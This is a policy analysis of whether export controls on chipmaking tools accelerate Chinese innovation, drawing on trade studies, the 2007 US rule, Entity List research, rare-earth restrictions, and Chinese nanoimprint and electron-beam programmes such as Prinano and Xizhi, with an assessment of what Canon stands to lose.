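The same ban can also hold a toolmaker back, because its machines may contain foreign parts and its engineers learn by taking foreign machines apart and working with people who have built them. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), describes several ways this learning happens. Local firms can reverse-engineer imported technology, foreign investors demonstrate methods that others imitate, and joint research gives engineers access to the newest knowledge.

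A hypothetical example shows how these effects combine. Suppose Chinese factories buy 20 machines of some type each year, and a domestic toolmaker must build 100 before its machine is as good as the foreign one. If imports are allowed and the factories buy only two domestic machines a year, the toolmaker needs 50 years to catch up. A ban gives it all 20 sales and cuts the time to five years. If the ban also cuts off its access to parts and teachers, so that it has to build 200 machines, catching up takes ten years.

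The ban speeds up development of a domestic machine in either case. But it also leaves the target country's factories without the good machines they would otherwise have had for five or ten years. After that, the factories have domestic machines, and the exporting countries can no longer hold them back by refusing to sell. Whether the ban was a mistake depends on whether the exporting countries care more about those five or ten years or the years that follow.

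### The 2007 rule and the products it left out

The most useful evidence on controlling particular products comes from a rule the United States adopted in June 2007. It required exporters to get a licence for certain civilian goods if they knew or should have known the goods would serve military purposes in China. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after public comments and a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported goods in any of the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only those in the 18 dropped categories.

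Many exporters feared penalties and avoided doubtful sales, so the rule worked almost like a ban. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their imports of these products from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries did not make up for the lost U.S. supply.

The affected firms then increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 percent, and those on other subjects rose by 41.6 percent. The firms were apparently changing their products and methods as well as trying to replace what they had lost.

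These firms correspond to chipmakers, which use the denied tool. The Chinese companies that supplied them with controlled types of product correspond to domestic toolmakers, and their response was much narrower. The suppliers' patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361 percent, with no significant change in other fields. The percentage is so large because the base was only about 0.02 applications per firm per year. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, or roughly 90 a year across the 1,321 affected suppliers.

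The supplier estimate may also be too high, because Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that entered the field after 2007 and failed before 2014 would be missing from the sample, while those that succeeded could be in it.

The result for importers is more robust but also has weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained significant but the increase in research spending did not. Officials had also kept products on the list mainly for their military usefulness, which gave the Chinese government its own reasons to support the same technologies. Its programme for chipmaking equipment, for example, began in 2008. Research and patents had followed similar trends in both groups before 2007, but this does not rule out an effect from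 state programmes that started at about that time. Most of the response came from private companies, which makes that explanation somewhat less likely.

Patents also don't show that a firm can build a working machine. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent, and the study does not establish whether the extra research made them more productive.

### Blacklisted companies and their suppliers

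Since 2019 the United States has made heavy use of the Entity List, which names companies instead of products. Studies of these companies disagree even about the direction of the effect. Cao and colleagues find less innovation, and Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, find no increase in research. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) find that the companies shrink. But *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* report more research.

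| Study | Chinese firms studied | Effect of being on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms added from 2013 to 2019, matched with similar patenting firms | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Matched firms, 2015–2022 | No increase in research spending or research intensity |
| Albertson and colleagues | Firms in a global company database | Lower revenue, employment and assets |
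| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58% in the next year |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Publicly traded companies, 2017–2022 | More patent applications and research spending |

Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. Research intensity is usually research spending divided by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls, even if the company spends nothing extra. The study that reports the 16.58 percent increase attributes it partly to government subsidies, which publicly traded companies may find easier to get than other companies do. A company can also spend more on research and achieve less with it, especially if it has lost its best partners.

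Cao and colleagues' results suggest that partners matter a great deal. The whole decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners patented at least as much as before. Companies with the most earlier patents were also less affected. After being blacklisted, companies worked less with Americans and more with inventors from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea.

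The effects also spread to companies that were not on the list. Patenting fell in fields that use the blacklisted companies' technologies and rose modestly in fields that supply them. The study of the 2007 rule also found that innovation increased among the restricted companies' suppliers. A control on chipmakers may therefore help Chinese toolmakers. A control on the toolmakers themselves, like the MATCH Act's ban on supplying their facilities, would be more likely to slow them down if they depend on foreign partners or parts.

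American controls also changed where Chinese companies buy. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), uses a database of business relationships to study 92 Chinese organisations on US control lists. In the three years after being listed, these organisations ended 70 to 76 percent more relationships with American suppliers than comparison firms did, and formed 49 to 60 percent more with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

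These figures count supplier relationships, not the value or quality of what was supplied. A new supplier of packaging material counts as much as a new supplier of etching machines. The database also relies on public information, and a blacklisted company has good reasons to keep its remaining American suppliers secret.

The American suppliers also did less business with Chinese customers that were not on any list, presumably because they feared that these customers would pass the goods on. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with such customers and formed about 40 percent fewer new ones. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 60 to 68 percent, but applying its own conversion formula to its estimates gives about 40.) Chinese suppliers can therefore gain unlisted customers as well as listed ones.

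Blacklisted companies also bought more from America's allies. Crosignani and colleagues find that revenues rose by 14 to 17 percent at these companies' suppliers in allied countries. So when the United States acts alone, some of the demand it cuts off goes to firms such as ASML instead of Chinese toolmakers. If the allies join in, the control denies China more tools, but it also leaves Chinese toolmakers with more of the market, which spurs their development further. The study cannot show which of these two effects grows faster.

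### Rare earths, with China as the seller

In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and catalysts. China does about 60 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of the processing. Prices abroad rose to between 10 and 45 times their previous level and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the restrictions after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

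Companies outside China responded by inventing ways to use smaller amounts of rare earths. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compared industries by how much they depended on rare earths and how easily they could replace them. Outside China, the more exposed industries filed more patents for using rare earths efficiently or avoiding them. NDTV, reporting on an early version of the paper, put the increase in the most exposed industries' stock of rare-earth patents at 7.4 percent.

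Exports from these industries also grew faster. For an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average (a typical difference between industries), export growth was 0.35 percentage points a year higher in 2010–2018 relative to 2002–2009. This did not happen in China, where rare earths remained plentiful.

The explanation is that an invention that saves a tenth of a scarce material is worth more to a company that spends more on it. If the price doubles and the company can cut its use by only a fifth, its spending rises by 60 percent, and so does the reward for the invention. If the company could easily switch to something else, its spending would fall, and it would have less reason to invent ways to use less of the material. Economists describe the first case as an elasticity of substitution below one, and estimates for rare earths are well below one in many industries.

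In this case, the users of the restricted product innovated to need less of it. A new patterning method could similarly reduce the need for EUV in a country without it, just as a motor without rare earths reduces a carmaker's need for them. If so, the EUV ban gives China a reason to develop nanoimprint. A control on nanoimprint itself would give China much less reason to develop it, because Chinese makers of advanced chips spend almost nothing on nanoimprint.

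The comparison with EUV also has limits. Rare earths stayed on sale at a high price, so companies could keep their factories running while they looked for alternatives, whereas China cannot buy an EUV machine at any price. The companies that reduced their use of rare earths, including Toyota, General Motors and Philips, also had strong laboratories and could buy nearly everything else they needed on open markets.

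### Models in which strict controls backfire

Alfaro and colleagues also built a mathematical model of world trade to find out when such restrictions backfire. If companies in the model cannot change their technology, China's export tax raises costs abroad, and the industries that depend on rare earths shrink there and expand in China. If companies can redirect their research, the same industries expand outside China, and the losses to other countries almost disappear.

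This result holds only if China is the only supplier, the material is hard to replace with other inputs, and companies can shift research towards using less of it. The response is stronger in industries that use more of the material. Even under these conditions, China as a whole still gains modestly in the model, although the policy fails to hold back foreign industries.

Liu and colleagues discuss two other models, which treat export controls as part of a contest between governments. In Becko and O'Connor's model, countries choose their peacetime trade and industrial policies partly to have leverage in a later conflict. Clayton and co-authors model economic coercion and the defences against it. The evidence from 2007 suggests another danger in such a contest. If a control causes the rival to innovate, the rival becomes less dependent, the government that imposed the control loses leverage,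 and both sides have more reason to cut their remaining ties.

Strict controls backfire in some models but not all. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could benefit the United States. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* finds no reason for unilateral controls in a version of its model that counts only consumption, so the case for them depends on how much a government values national security. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about how technology spreads and what governments want.

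The rare-earth model offers the clearest prediction for an immature tool. In the model, innovation starts with industries that already need the restricted product, and the less they use it, the weaker their response. A preemptive control should therefore cause little innovation while the tool is immature. This is a weak argument for acting early, because if no one needs the tool yet, withholding it has no immediate effect. The model also leaves out Chinese toolmakers, which might see a future market in supplying the restricted tool.

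### Why etching tools advanced and scanners did not

Chinese toolmakers have progressed much faster on some types of tool than on others. At the end of 2025, analysts estimated that China met roughly half of its own demand for equipment that cleans wafers and removes resist, a market that Japanese firms used to dominate. Naura's etching machines were in use in 14-nanometre production, and the company was testing them on one of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines. It also supplied etching tools for memory chips with more than 300 layers. Machines from Naura and AMEC, a smaller Chinese rival, were replacing some of the advanced ones that factories had previously bought from Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

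Lithography is far behind, with only about five domestic immersion scanners planned for 2026. Reuters counted a record 421 orders by state-affiliated organisations for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan ($120 million) in total, or about the price of two ASML immersion scanners. The orders averaged about $290,000 each, so most must have been for parts or simple machines.

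The timing of the controls fits the idea that banning foreign tools creates customers for domestic ones. The American restrictions cut China's advanced factories off from many etching and deposition tools, but the factories could still buy most immersion scanners until the Dutch rules tightened. Domestic toolmakers advanced in etching and deposition but lagged in immersion scanners.

How hard each tool is to make and adopt explains at least as much. Etching and cleaning tools need nothing like Zeiss's lenses, the part that Chinese scanner projects have found hardest to replace. Etching tools are also easier to try out, because a factory can use a new one for a single undemanding step and keep its foreign machines for the rest. Trying a new scanner is riskier because the layers it prints must line up with those from the scanners already there. China has gone furthest in cleaning equipment,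 which is relatively simple, so the pattern would probably look much the same if difficulty were the only cause.

The Chinese government has meanwhile begun to create demand for domestic equipment by requiring chipmakers to buy it. According to three people who spoke to Reuters, officials have told chipmakers that want to build or expand a plant to prove that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. The rule is unpublished. Officials usually reject applications that fall short. They would prefer a much higher share and eventually want plants to use only domestic tools. One of the sources said the rule had accelerated Naura's progress in etching.

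The rule makes chipmakers buy a quota of Chinese machines even when they could legally import better ones, so Chinese toolmakers no longer need a foreign ban to have a protected market. But officials relax the rule for advanced production lines, where domestic equipment is not yet fully available. Chipmakers can presumably also fill the quota with etching and cleaning machines and keep importing lithography scanners. A foreign ban on advanced lithography would therefore still give Chinese toolmakers customers that the rule does not.

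### Would China have done this anyway?

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before the American controls of 2019 and 2022. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* dates the most ambitious programme to 2014 and 2015. It estimates that about $150 billion of public money has gone into the effort, which was meant to produce 70 percent of the country's chip supply at home by the end of 2025. Anyone who simply compared China before and after 2019 would therefore attribute to the controls progress that the subsidies had already funded.

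It is also hard to tell whether the controls increased patenting. Naura filed 779 patents in 2025, more than double its figure for 2020 or 2021, but it might have done so without any controls because patenting had been growing rapidly throughout the Chinese economy. Cao and colleagues report that Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 applications a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022.

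The controls seem to have affected customers more than funding. According to the former Naura employee, Chinese chipmakers kept choosing American tools through years of generous state support and switched only when they could no longer get them. This is one person's recollection, and Naura gained from the switch, but the account agrees with the broader finding that blacklisted companies turned to Chinese suppliers.

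Without the controls, China would probably still have spent heavily and made many of its own cleaning and simpler etching machines. Its leading factories would have bought fewer of the harder-to-make machines from domestic firms. The government might also have introduced its quota later or enforced it less strictly. The push for self-sufficiency sped up after the restrictions tightened, and a third round of the state's chip investment fund followed in 2024, with 344 billion yuan ($49 billion).

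Another control today would probably speed up China's own development less than the first ones did. In 2007 many Chinese companies had little reason to expect to lose American supplies. After the restrictions on Huawei and SMIC and the denial of EUV, every Chinese chipmaker has to plan for that possibility. The 49 percent rise in research spending after the 2007 rule is therefore a poor guide to how China would react to a new control on nanoimprint.

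### Do foreign scanners keep Chinese ones out?

If bans create customers for domestic toolmakers, continued sales should take those customers away. The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein bases an alternative policy on this reasoning. The United States and its allies would let China buy some immersion scanners but control their specifications, and Chinese toolmakers would never break into the market. The chips made on these scanners would gradually become obsolete, so Washington could wait.

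Continued scanner sales to China probably delay Chinese scanners, by reducing both the demand for them and the pressure on officials to insist on them, but are unlikely to prevent them altogether. @lithos_graphein says that selling some scanners would block Chinese rivals "forever". The main evidence for this is Nikon's failure to get its scanners into advanced factories, but no government has ordered those factories to buy them. Beijing can give such orders to Chinese chipmakers and has begun to do so for other tools.

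People who want to stop the sales put more weight on the next few years. According to @lithos_graphein, they reason that China will eventually have its own scanners, which will make the controls useless, so the allies should deny it advanced chips while they can. Some also believe that extremely powerful AI is close and that the West must have it first. On that view, it hardly matters who supplies China's scanners in 2035. In the example with 20 machines a year, these advocates care most about the five or ten years when Chinese factories would lack good machines. Someone who expects AI competition to last for decades has more reason to keep China dependent on ASML.

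Neither side's reasoning applies easily to a tool with no installed base. Chinese chipmakers don't depend on Canon as they do on ASML, and buying a few nanoimprint machines would not change that. To keep Prinano out of advanced chips, Canon would have to sell China many machines and make them work well, which a preemptive control would be meant to prevent. But Canon could sell machines for making optical parts, Prinano's existing market, and take customers from it there without necessarily helping China make AI processors.

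A nanoimprint ban would also lack the effects that helped Naura. No Chinese factory would have idle Canon machines that needed spare parts, and no large orders would pass to a domestic firm. The ban could still encourage investors by assuring them that Canon would not return with a better machine once the technology worked. But investors have had much of that assurance since 2023, when Canon's chief executive said he did not think the company could sell the machine to China.

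## Is China's work on alternative patterning a response to export controls?

Most of China's work on alternative patterning does not seem to be a response to export controls, judging by when it began. China's best-known nanoimprint firm was founded in 2017, a year before Washington began pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales. Chinese research on electron beams, accelerators and self-assembling polymers also began before SMIC was denied an EUV machine in 2019. Controls have probably helped some of these programmes since then, by sending them customers who could no longer buy abroad and by strengthening their case for public money. This help is clearest for electron-beam writers, while Chinese nanoimprint machines seem to have found buyers mainly because they are cheap.

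### Prinano's first chipmaking machine

Ge Haixiong founded Prinano in Hangzhou in 2017 after studying under Stephen Chou, who pioneered nanoimprint in the United States in the 1990s, according to ifeng's *完全绕开ASML深紫外光刻路线！国产真空气压式晶圆级纳米压印光刻机成本降至DUV 1/10* (2026). As a specialist in the field, Ge had reason to start the company even without export controls.

The company took eight years to deliver a chipmaking machine. EEFocus' *比肩光刻机* (2025) reports that a Chinese customer accepted the first one, the PL-SR, on 1 August 2025. Like Canon's machine, it deposits resist with an inkjet and imprints one field at a time. The resist left at the bottom of the imprinted pattern averages less than 10 nanometres thick and varies by less than 2 nanometres. Its thickness matters because the factory has to etch through it evenly before reaching the silicon.

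Prinano says the PL-SR can print lines narrower than 10 nanometres, compared with Canon's 14, but line width depends mostly on the template. Overlay is a better measure of the machine, and Prinano has not disclosed it. Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs* guesses that the overlay target is between 1 and 10 nanometres. But according to a DIGITIMES report reposted on SemiWiki, the company has yet to get overlay below 10 nanometres, though it hopes to. If so, the PL-SR's overlay was much worse than the 4 nanometres that Canon guarantees.

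Van Gerven (2025) pointed out in *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* that the tool's throughput was also unclear. Almost three months after the delivery, Koch and Patel called Prinano "much less mature" than Canon.

Prinano has not named the buyer, which makes specialty chips. Prinano says it has done initial tests for memory, small displays, optical chips and advanced packaging, but does not mention processors. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025), relaying the Chinese outlet ICsmart, describes flash memory as a good fit. Chinese flash makers are also the customers most likely to want Canon's machine and be unable to get it, so a sale to one of them would be good evidence that the control had helped Prinano. Prinano had not disclosed any such order by June 2026.

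The control on Canon's machine is unlikely to have started the PL-SR project. Prinano delivered its machine less than two years after Canon launched its own in October 2023. Canon took nine years to go from buying Molecular Imprints to launching a production tool, so Prinano was probably at work well before Canon's launch. The wider controls of 2019 and 2022 could still have led the company to aim at chips instead of easier products.

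### Litra's lidar chips

Prinano's second announcement, on 5 June 2026, was about a different machine, the PL-AS. It uses air pressure to press a template onto a whole 8-inch wafer at once, which is faster than working field by field. Prinano said it had validated mass production of optical chips this way with Shenzhen Litra Technology, at a tenth of the cost of DUV. Liu reported that the company stressed that the process avoided DUV altogether.

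The customer, Litra (力策科技), makes lidar sensors, which measure distance with a laser. Its company presentation, *源头创新赋能激光雷达*, describes a chip it was developing that uses an array of tiny optical antennas to steer the beam electrically, with no moving parts. Litra had already put the design through four trial production runs and expected a prototype in the second quarter of 2023. ifeng's *刚刚！国产光刻机新突破* (2026) reports that the PL-AS is meant to mass-produce these chips for cars and consumer devices.

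Optical chips are much easier to make than processors. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026) gives the machine's alignment as "sub-100nm", which could be up to 25 times looser than Canon's guarantee. That may be good enough for a product with only a few layers, but it is too loose for advanced processors. TrendForce adds that Prinano does not intend to compete in processors or AI chips.

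The cost claim is plausible in principle. An optical chip can combine features of a few dozen nanometres and several micrometres. A scanner may need several steps to print them all, whereas a template stamps them together. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* notes that Prinano did not disclose production volumes, yield, defect density or shipments, and that no outside party had validated the results. Without the yield, outsiders cannot calculate the cost of each working chip.

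Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026), a commentary on the delivery, presents nanoimprint as something Chinese firms can afford and obtain, given the uncertainty about export controls. Price probably explains Litra's choice better than the controls do. The strictest controls on DUV cover immersion scanners, and a maker of optical chips on 8-inch wafers would more likely use a dry one. Under the current American formula, a dry 193-nanometre scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.93 has a resolution of about 52 nanometres, which is above the 45-nanometre limit for control. Chinese buyers took most of ASML's dry machines in 2024, so Litra could very likely have bought one, though it may have worried about losing parts and service later.

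### The firms that make optical parts

China also has nanoimprint firms that hardly compete with Canon. Huxiu reports that Qingdao Tianren builds about 30 machines a year, mostly for making biochips and the waveguides that carry an image to the eye in augmented-reality glasses. SVG Tech, in Suzhou, makes machines and templates for its own use and had not yet started volume production of the waveguides it plans to sell. SVG Tech was founded in 2001 and Tianren in 2015, both before the EUV dispute.

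Their customers need fine repeating patterns at a low price, with or without the EUV ban and the controls on immersion scanners. Chinese laboratories were also using nanoimprint long before the chip controls. The National Center for Nanoscience and Technology's *纳米压印系统* (2013) describes a machine in Beijing that imprinted wafers up to 150 millimetres wide for semiconductor, optical and biological research.

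Huxiu's figures warrant some caution, because it also repeats a consultancy's claim that Samsung used nanoimprint to mass-produce flash memory in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with Kioxia still verifying mass production in 2026. But even if Tianren builds far fewer than 30 machines a year, China would have a nanoimprint industry without any export controls on Canon.

### The Xizhi electron-beam writer

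Two weeks after Prinano's first delivery, Hangzhou announced another machine, an electron-beam writer called Xizhi that Zhejiang University's quantum research institute had built. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) gives its precision as 0.6 nanometres and its line width as 8 nanometres.

The line width is how fine a line the machine can draw. The 0.6 nanometres is probably the smallest movement of the wafer stage that the machine can measure. Electron-beam writers commonly track the stage with a 633-nanometre laser and divide the wavelength into 1,024 steps, which gives 0.6 nanometres. The figure doesn't mean that Xizhi can line up two layers that precisely.

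Public institutions paid for much of the work. A provincial key laboratory developed the machine, and TrendForce's *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (2025) describes it as one of the first projects at a base the university set up to commercialise its research. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025) says that Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, and several research institutes were discussing purchases, at a price below the international average.

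An electron-beam writer like this suits research because it needs no mask. An engineer developing a quantum chip may change the design many times and make only a few copies, so making a new mask for each version would waste time and money. The same flexibility makes electron beams the standard way to write masks and nanoimprint templates, since the factory needs only one original.

Volume production needs speed, but the physics of the electron beam limits how fast it can write. A stronger current exposes the resist faster, but electrons repel one another, so the beam spreads and the lines blur. The best way around this is to use many weak beams at once, according to *Technological Evolution and Future Development Trends of Electron Beam Lithography*, a 2025 review by Guo, Wang and colleagues, whose group works on such machines. A mask writer from the Austrian firm IMS has 262,000 separately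 controlled beams and writes a complex mask for the 7-nanometre generation in about ten hours. An older type with a single shaped beam may take more than 30.

Even the IMS machine would be far too slow for wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer has about five times the area of the pattern on a mask, so at the same speed one layer would take roughly two days, compared with under a minute on an EUV scanner. Xizhi, with its single beam, would be much slower still, so using it for production would not undermine the EUV ban. It could, however, write small templates for nanoimprint experiments.

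### Had foreign suppliers stopped selling such machines to China?

A member of the Xizhi team said export controls had long prevented leading Chinese institutions from buying similar machines. One of the city's articles names the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and Zhejiang Lab as examples. The other, published three days later, names Zhejiang University's own laboratories instead of Zhejiang Lab.

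The claim cannot be true of every Chinese laboratory. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* describes a working EBPG 5200, an electron-beam writer from the German firm Raith that draws lines of 8 nanometres or less. Its specifications fall within the current American export-control entry for such machines, so either the university bought it before a licence was required or a government approved the sale.

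The claim is more believable for USTC, a leading centre of quantum research that the United States put on the Entity List in May 2024 because of that work. Japanese and German suppliers do not need American permission for every sale, but their own governments also require licences, and a supplier might refuse such a customer to avoid trouble. Some Chinese buyers could therefore probably get foreign machines while others could not, and those who could not were Xizhi's first market.

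China also has electron-beam writers other than Xizhi. Guo and colleagues name several other developers, including a research institute of the state electronics group CETC and the Beijing company Jinjing, whose Pharos 310 draws features smaller than 15 nanometres and already has several users. They write that Chinese work in the field started early, in the 1970s, but then faded and stalled for a long time. It resumed only in the past decade or so, as the state began to treat semiconductors and advanced manufacturing as strategic.

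That puts the revival at around 2015, during China's big push for self-sufficiency in chips and before the main American controls. Controls on electron-beam writers themselves may be older, so they could have contributed. If so, China went many years without good domestic machines before responding.

### Accelerators, X-rays and self-assembling materials

Tsinghua University has the best-known Chinese project to make light for lithography with an accelerator. It aims to keep electrons circulating in a ring in bunches so short that they radiate in step on every lap. Daniel Ratner and Alexander Chao proposed the idea in the United States in 2010. Chao and Tsinghua's Tang Chuanxiang began planning an experiment in 2017, and a team of Chinese and German researchers carried it out at a ring in Berlin. They reported in *Nature* in February 2021 that the basic mechanism worked. The ring would supply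 only the EUV light, so a factory would still need the rest of a scanner.

The project began as physics research and became linked to export controls later. By the time the paper appeared, the United States had blacklisted Huawei and SMIC. Tang said then that such a light source might solve the central "chokehold" problem in building a Chinese EUV machine, using a common Chinese expression for dependence on foreign technology. The project might well exist without the controls, because powerful light sources are useful in many sciences, but it would have had a weaker case for chipmaking funds.

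Public excitement has far exceeded engineering progress. In September 2023, posts on Chinese social media presented a ring-shaped building site as a giant lithography factory. The engineering firm working on it explained that it was Beijing's new synchrotron, a research facility under construction since 2019.

Chinese work on X-ray patterning is older still. By 2015 scientists at Shanghai's synchrotron were describing equipment that crosses beams of soft X-rays to print fine repeating patterns. The method is useful for testing resists, but it cannot print an arbitrary circuit.

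Chinese chemists have also worked on self-assembling polymers. In 2019 Hai Deng's group at Fudan University reported one that quickly separates into regions smaller than 5 nanometres. That research must have started before SMIC was denied its machine, and groups in the United States, Europe and South Korea were doing similar work without facing export controls. This kind of laboratory chemistry is cheap and easy to publish, so it would almost certainly have happened anyway.

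### Cause, help or coincidence?

| Programme | When it began | Results so far | Likely role of export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinano | 2017 | Chip tool delivered in 2025, optical-chip tool in 2026 | Did not cause it; may have steered it towards chips and helped sales |
| Tianren and SVG Tech | 2015 and 2001 | Machines for optical parts | Little or none |
| Xizhi and other electron-beam writers | Revival around 2015 | Research machines on sale | Probably created some of the customers |
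| Tsinghua's accelerator source | 2017 | Proof of principle in 2021 | Strengthened the case for funding |
| Self-assembling polymers | Before 2019 | Laboratory materials | Little or none |

Start dates are the best evidence available, but an old programme can grow much faster after a control is imposed. Budgets would show that growth better, but few of these organisations publish them. The 2025 symposium on advanced lithography in Suzhou drew more than 300 Chinese companies and institutes, according to SemiWiki, and at least some of them surely entered the field because foreign tools had become hard to get.

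People's statements about their motives are weaker evidence. The Xizhi team and Tang both referred to foreign restrictions or dependence. Prinano has talked of building a self-reliant supply chain, but the explicit claims that its machines are a response to export controls come mainly from commentators. For example, Techzine's *China chases Canon’s chipmaking process as ASML alternative* describes the company as part of a domestic supply chain that can withstand restrictions. That article relies on TrendForce, which relied on ICsmart, so the three are not independent sources.

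Developers also have good reason to mention the controls even if the controls didn't prompt their work. In CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a study of the Xizhi announcement, Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin explain that Chinese universities, firms and local governments compete for Beijing's attention and use good news to win recognition and funds. A machine that overcomes a foreign embargo makes better news than a cheaper equivalent of an import. Wentz and Lin expect little commercial payoff from Xizhi, though they accept that it gives Chinese researchers a tool some of them could not get before.

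They also point out that the Chinese government identified lithography as a strategic technology in its 2006 long-term science plan. American controls came later and made an existing policy more urgent. The state's third chip fund, set up after the controls tightened, prioritized chipmaking equipment. Wentz and Lin worry that such money leads to duplicated projects and technical dead ends. Guo and colleagues would benefit from more funding, but they also warn against redundant investment in electron-beam writers.

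The products also suggest that these programmes are not mainly a response to the controls on advanced chips. The machines that have found customers make lidar chips, optical parts and quantum devices, whereas programmes responding to those controls would be expected to aim mostly at processors and memory. Prinano's PL-SR looks most like a response, because the company compares it with Canon's machine and has tested it for memory. Firms can also start with easy products and work up to harder ones, so Prinano's choice of lidar chips does not rule out larger ambitions.

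Without the controls, China would probably still have Prinano, Tianren, SVG Tech, the Tsinghua project and the polymer research. It would probably have electron-beam writers too, but with fewer buyers, since laboratories would often choose a proven import if they could. A stricter control on Canon would therefore not create a Chinese nanoimprint industry, but it could lead the flash makers to buy from Prinano if they would otherwise have obtained licences for Canon's machine.

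Controls on parts could instead hold back Chinese toolmakers. Guo and colleagues report that Chinese makers of electron-beam writers still import some core components and depend on foreign firms to maintain them. Their vacuum pumps are mostly German or Japanese, and high-performance electron sources remain one of the main technical obstacles. Beijing's city government subsidizes up to 30 percent of the contract price for the first machines of a new type, but this doesn't help a toolmaker that cannot get the parts to build them.

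## What would Canon and other toolmakers lose?

A control that kept nanoimprint machines out of China would cost Canon little revenue at first, because it sells very few of them. If China would otherwise have bought five a year, Canon would lose roughly 5 to 11 percent of its lithography sales and less than 1 percent of its total sales. It would lose much more if Chinese factories would otherwise have been the first to use the machines in volume, or if governments extended the control to Canon's older scanners. Most of the American start-ups have no Chinese sales to lose, but some European toolmakers do.

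### Canon's investment in nanoimprint

Canon (2014) announced its purchase of Molecular Imprints in February 2014, after five years of joint development. It did not disclose the price, but analysts estimated it at about ¥10 billion, then worth $98 million, according to Silicon UK's *Canon To Buy US Nanotech Chip Firm*. The deal covered only the semiconductor business. The rest became an independent company (Molecular Imprints, 2014).

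Canon has since paid for 12 years of nanoimprint engineering, but it does not publish how much of its research budget goes to this work. An export control can reduce what Canon earns from that investment.

The earnings have been slow to arrive. According to Asia Times, Toshiba announced in 2016 that it would make flash memory by nanoimprint, and Canon hoped to see mass production by 2019. Kioxia, which took over Toshiba's memory business, then reportedly planned to start in 2025. In July 2026, Canon's *2026年第2四半期 決算説明会* (2026) gave 2027 as the target.

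Canon has not published how many nanoimprint machines it has shipped. Kioxia has had nanoimprint equipment at its Yokkaichi plant for years. In September 2024, Canon sent an FPA-1200NZ2C to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium in Austin. It shipped another machine in June 2026 to a customer that was already evaluating the technology. Canon says several customers are now testing production on their own wafers and that it plans further shipments.

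Canon's sales target is modest. Kazunori Iwamoto, an executive in its optical products business, told GMI Post that the company aimed to sell 10 to 20 machines a year over the next five years. Canon's finance chief, Minoru Asada, was more cautious in January 2024, saying it was too early to know when the machines would contribute to sales, according to Reuters' *Japan's Canon says interest in new chipmaking tools exceed expectations* (2024).

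Canon has not published a price either. It told the Financial Times, in an interview republished by Yole Group, that the process would be "one digit" cheaper than EUV, which probably translates a Japanese expression for a factor of ten. The newspaper put the price of an EUV machine at more than $150 million, and VerWey put it at about $350 million in 2023. A tenth of those prices would be $15 million to $35 million.

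Canon may also earn money from nanoimprint without printing circuits. It plans to sell a machine in 2027 that uses the same inkjet and pressing techniques to flatten a wafer's surface (Canon, 2026). Because the American export-control entry for imprint tools depends on feature size, it might not cover a machine that only flattens wafers.

### The older scanners

Canon's lithography revenue comes almost entirely from older optical machines. In July, Canon expected to sell 157 i-line machines, which use 365-nanometre light, and 70 KrF machines, which use 248-nanometre light, in 2026. Its table of unit sales has no line for nanoimprint. In 2021 it sold 140 machines in all, according to a Canon presentation from February 2026.

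These machines cannot pattern the finest layers of an advanced chip, but chipmakers need them for coarser layers and for packaging, so the AI boom has helped Canon even without nanoimprint. Canon was planning to double its KrF sales in the second half of 2026 from a year earlier, mainly to supply memory makers. 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン1〜9月期、純利益12％増の2464億円 医療機器の部材不足で通期予想下げ* (2026) reports that in October Canon cut its 2026 sales forecast for the whole Industrial Group from ¥353.7 billion to ¥338.6 billion because construction at customers' sites was delayed, not because demand for scanners was weak.

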